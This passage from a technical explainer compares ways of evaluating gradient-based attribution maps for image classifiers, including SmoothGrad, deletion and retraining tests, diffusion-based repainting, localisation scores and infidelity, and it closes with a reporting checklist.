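SmoothGrad does best with signed values, but with absolute values its maps remain fairly similar. Some similarity is expected because the earlier layers, which detect edges and textures, kept their trained weights. The photograph itself may also contribute, since the paper's maps for photographs are multiplied by the input. The check should therefore use the form of the map that people will look at.

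Similar maps can come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes the backward calculation takes through a network, as well as the resulting maps. After randomisation, the routes changed almost completely, even where a map kept some of its structure.

A check that takes less computation is to explain a different class for the same image and compare the two maps. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) did this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, the SmoothGrad maps for the original class and a random other class had an average similarity of 0.024. But the standard deviation was 0.20, so the two maps can be more alike for a particular image.

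Randomisation tests do not detect problems caused by correlated features. The thermometer model with weights (10, −9) passes the test even though its credit is split arbitrarily, because random weights give an unrelated map.

### Comparing with correlated samples

In the two-feature model, switching to correlated noise removed the strong negative value for x₂. With photographs, the two maps normally differ somewhat because correlated noise leaves more fine grain. Summing the values over small patches makes it easier to see whether the emphasis has moved to another part of the picture.

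For expected gradients, one can compare the attributions from random references with those from realistic references that resemble the input, such as healthy versions of a patient's scan. Changing the references also changes the output difference that the attributions explain, so unrealistic blends of input and reference aren't necessarily the cause of a disagreement.

### Why deletion tests share the problem

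Deletion tests replace the highest-ranked pixels with grey, black or blurred values, and a fast fall in the class score counts as a success. But this creates unrealistic images too, and the score may fall because the images are unrealistic rather than because information is missing.

The two-feature model shows how the test can confirm an artefact. At (1, 1), the score is 1. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0 makes the difference between the features large enough to cross the bend, and the score rises to 8. This seems to confirm SmoothGrad's finding that x₂ has a strong negative influence. But replacing x₂ with 0.99, its average when x₁ is 1, leaves the score at 1.

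Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

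### A test with realistic edits

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) propose a more realistic test in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the parts of a photograph that an explanation ranks highest:

1. find the class with the second-highest score;
2. average the explanation over patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the top 10% to 50%;
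3. ask the generator to repaint those patches as the second class;
4. check whether the network now predicts that class.

A successful change counts for more if the explanation of the new picture highlights the repainted patches or areas that already supported the second class. Cohen and colleagues tested ResNet-50, VGG and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet pictures, and AlexNet on pictures of cats and dogs. They restricted the ImageNet tests to classes that the generator could draw recognisably (661 for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for the transformer).

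For all three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in the tests that deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour. Grad-CAM or FullGrad did better than SmoothGrad in the repainting test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered, so changing them disrupts the whole picture.

They also measured how well each test separated real explanations from random ones. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the distance between the explanation methods' average score and the score for random pixels.

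| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On the vision transformer, repainting had no clear advantage over blurring or using the average colour. Cohen and colleagues think transformers handle unrealistic images better.

The results are good evidence that SmoothGrad's first place depended on how the tests altered the pictures, but weaker evidence that Grad-CAM explains the networks better. Repainting works on whole patches, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse maps. The random comparison used scattered pixels, so the test may partly separate compact maps from scattered ones. In a survey of 22 people that collected 656 responses, participants strongly preferred the maps that the repainting test ranked first. However, they judged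 which map fitted the picture and its predicted class, and could not see what the network used.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues had tried to fix deletion tests differently. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should reduce the new network's accuracy more. They tested 18 methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting.

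Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, although it averaged 15 of them. Integrated gradients and the other single-map methods did no better than random rankings, while Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better. The result drew attention to squared averages, but later studies found problems with the test.

Retraining removes one effect of unrealistic images but changes what the test measures. If a model uses only the first of the two identical thermometers, an explanation that gives that thermometer all the credit is correct. But when the test removes it, the new model learns to use the other one, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of a group of redundant features is removed. They recommend removing different shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

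*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels may also help the new network learn to classify the image. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several studies have found problems with filling all the missing pixels with one fixed value.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that blurring a finished map can improve its score, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image collections, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. In ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such problems, blurring helped in 78 of 81.

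They trace this to the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle, neither of which depends on the network:

| Share removed | Accuracy, single pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Correlation between pixels probably explains much of this gap. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing rectangle. Maps that highlight large connected areas therefore score better on the test, whether or not the network relies on those areas.

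### What object masks can prove

Localisation tests compare a map with the outline of the object. *Playing the Network Backward* reports results for 565 photographs from ImageNet-S, which provides the outlines. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the object. A second measure is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the outline. SmoothGrad used 50 samples, with a noise level chosen on 50 separate photographs.

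| Network | Pointing game: gradient | Pointing game: SmoothGrad | Share on object: gradient | Share on object: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.361 | 0.706 | 0.411 | 0.517 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.556 | 0.789 | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| VGG-16 | 0.738 | 0.782 | 0.522 | 0.533 |

SmoothGrad improved the pointing game score much more than it increased the share of attribution on the object. A single noisy pixel outside the object can make a raw gradient fail the pointing game. Averaging removes many such pixels but doesn't necessarily move much of the total attribution.

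SmoothGrad barely improved on the raw gradient in a different localisation test. Satkiewicz and colleagues combined photographs into mosaics and measured how much attribution fell on the parts showing the class being explained. With a ResNet-50, the score was 0.634 for the raw gradient and 0.640 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad may therefore be better at finding an object against its background than at separating the evidence for one class from the evidence for another.

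Pointing game scores also depend on how ties are broken. Kernel SHAP gives every pixel in a region the same value, so the whole top region ties for first place. It scored 0.961 on ViT-B/16 because a hit required only one pixel of that region to fall inside the outline. Its score fell considerably when *Playing the Network Backward* instead tested one random pixel from the region.

A good score shows that the map usually points to the object but, as with XAI-TRIS, not that the network uses the highlighted pixels. The evidence is stronger when the researchers know what the network uses, for example because they planted a clue in the training data.

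Yeh and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds and frogs, each next to a written caption. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people used the explanations to guess which one each network relied on. With SmoothGrad they were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 47% for the raw gradient and 53% for integrated gradients. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation designed around the two halves of the image. That explanation had an advantage because it assumed that the clue filled one half, but the result shows how useful the right grouping can be.

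### Infidelity and the choice of perturbation

Infidelity measures how well an explanation predicts changes in the score. Yeh and colleagues define it as

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the explanation and I is a random change subtracted from the input. I·φ is the predicted fall in the score, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. φ has to be a sensitivity, but attributions from expected gradients already include a difference from the references, so the user has to convert them to sensitivities before comparing the two kinds of explanation.

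The result depends on which changes I represents. In the two-feature model at (1, 1), SmoothGrad gives (2.44, −1.44) with independent noise and (1, 0) with correlated noise:

| Change to the input | Actual fall in the score | Squared error of (2.44, −1.44) | Squared error of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fall by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ falls by 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| x₂ falls by 1 | −7 | 30.9 | 49 |

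Neither explanation is better for all three changes. The first change preserves the correlation but can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The explanation made with independent noise does better on the third change because that change moves the input to the far side of the bend.

Yeh and colleagues derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity for a given kind of change to the input. If the changes are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, their formula and the SmoothGrad identity imply that the best explanation is SmoothGrad at the same σ. With correlated normal noise, it is SmoothGrad with that correlated noise. A test that uses the same noise as the explanation is therefore biased in that explanation's favour.

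For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches rather than single pixels, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel contained. Smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24 in this test on ImageNet, but from 4.12 to 1.84 in a test that made noisy changes to handwritten digits.

More recently, Satkiewicz and colleagues reported an average infidelity of 83.3 for the raw gradient, 66.9 for SmoothGrad and 69.1 for GradientShap with a ResNet-50, with standard deviations of about 60 to 70 across the 1,000 photographs. These values are on a different scale from the 2019 figures and can't be compared with them, because infidelity depends on the size of the changes and of the scores.

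Satkiewicz and colleagues consider infidelity especially suitable for images because it can account for correlated pixels that form edges and textures. It does so only if the test changes those pixels together in a realistic way. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the map, so rescaling or clipping the map for display changes its score.

They also measured the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. This was 0.952 for the raw gradient, 0.639 for SmoothGrad and 1.400 for GradientShap, the highest of all the methods they tested. Sampling error may contribute to GradientShap's result, since new random references can change the explanation even if the input stays the same.

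### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and score, the features and display, the references, the treatment of absent features, the sampling, the mathematical guarantees, the sampling error, a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known problems. They do not present it as an established standard.

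For the methods here, the details that most affect the meaning of a map could look like this in a report on an image classifier:

| Detail | SmoothGrad example | Expected gradients example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Gazelle" score before conversion to a probability | The same |
| Noise or references | σ = 15% of the pixel range, independent for each pixel | Random images from the full training set |
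| Samples | n = 200, reliability 0.92 | n = 500, with the sampling error of the total |
| Sign | Averaged with signs, absolute values taken afterwards | Signed |
| Grouping | Largest value among a pixel's colour channels | Sums over patches of 8 by 8 pixels |
| Question about correlation | How does the score respond when pixels change independently? | How do the network's inputs produce the difference from the average prediction? |

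The report should also name the checks that failed and describe how any faithfulness test altered the input. Sarpong and Commey recommend using at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and warn against relying on a single metric. They cite work in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

These details also help when two explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same score and use the same features, then comparing their references and how they treat absent features, and finally measuring the sampling error of each.
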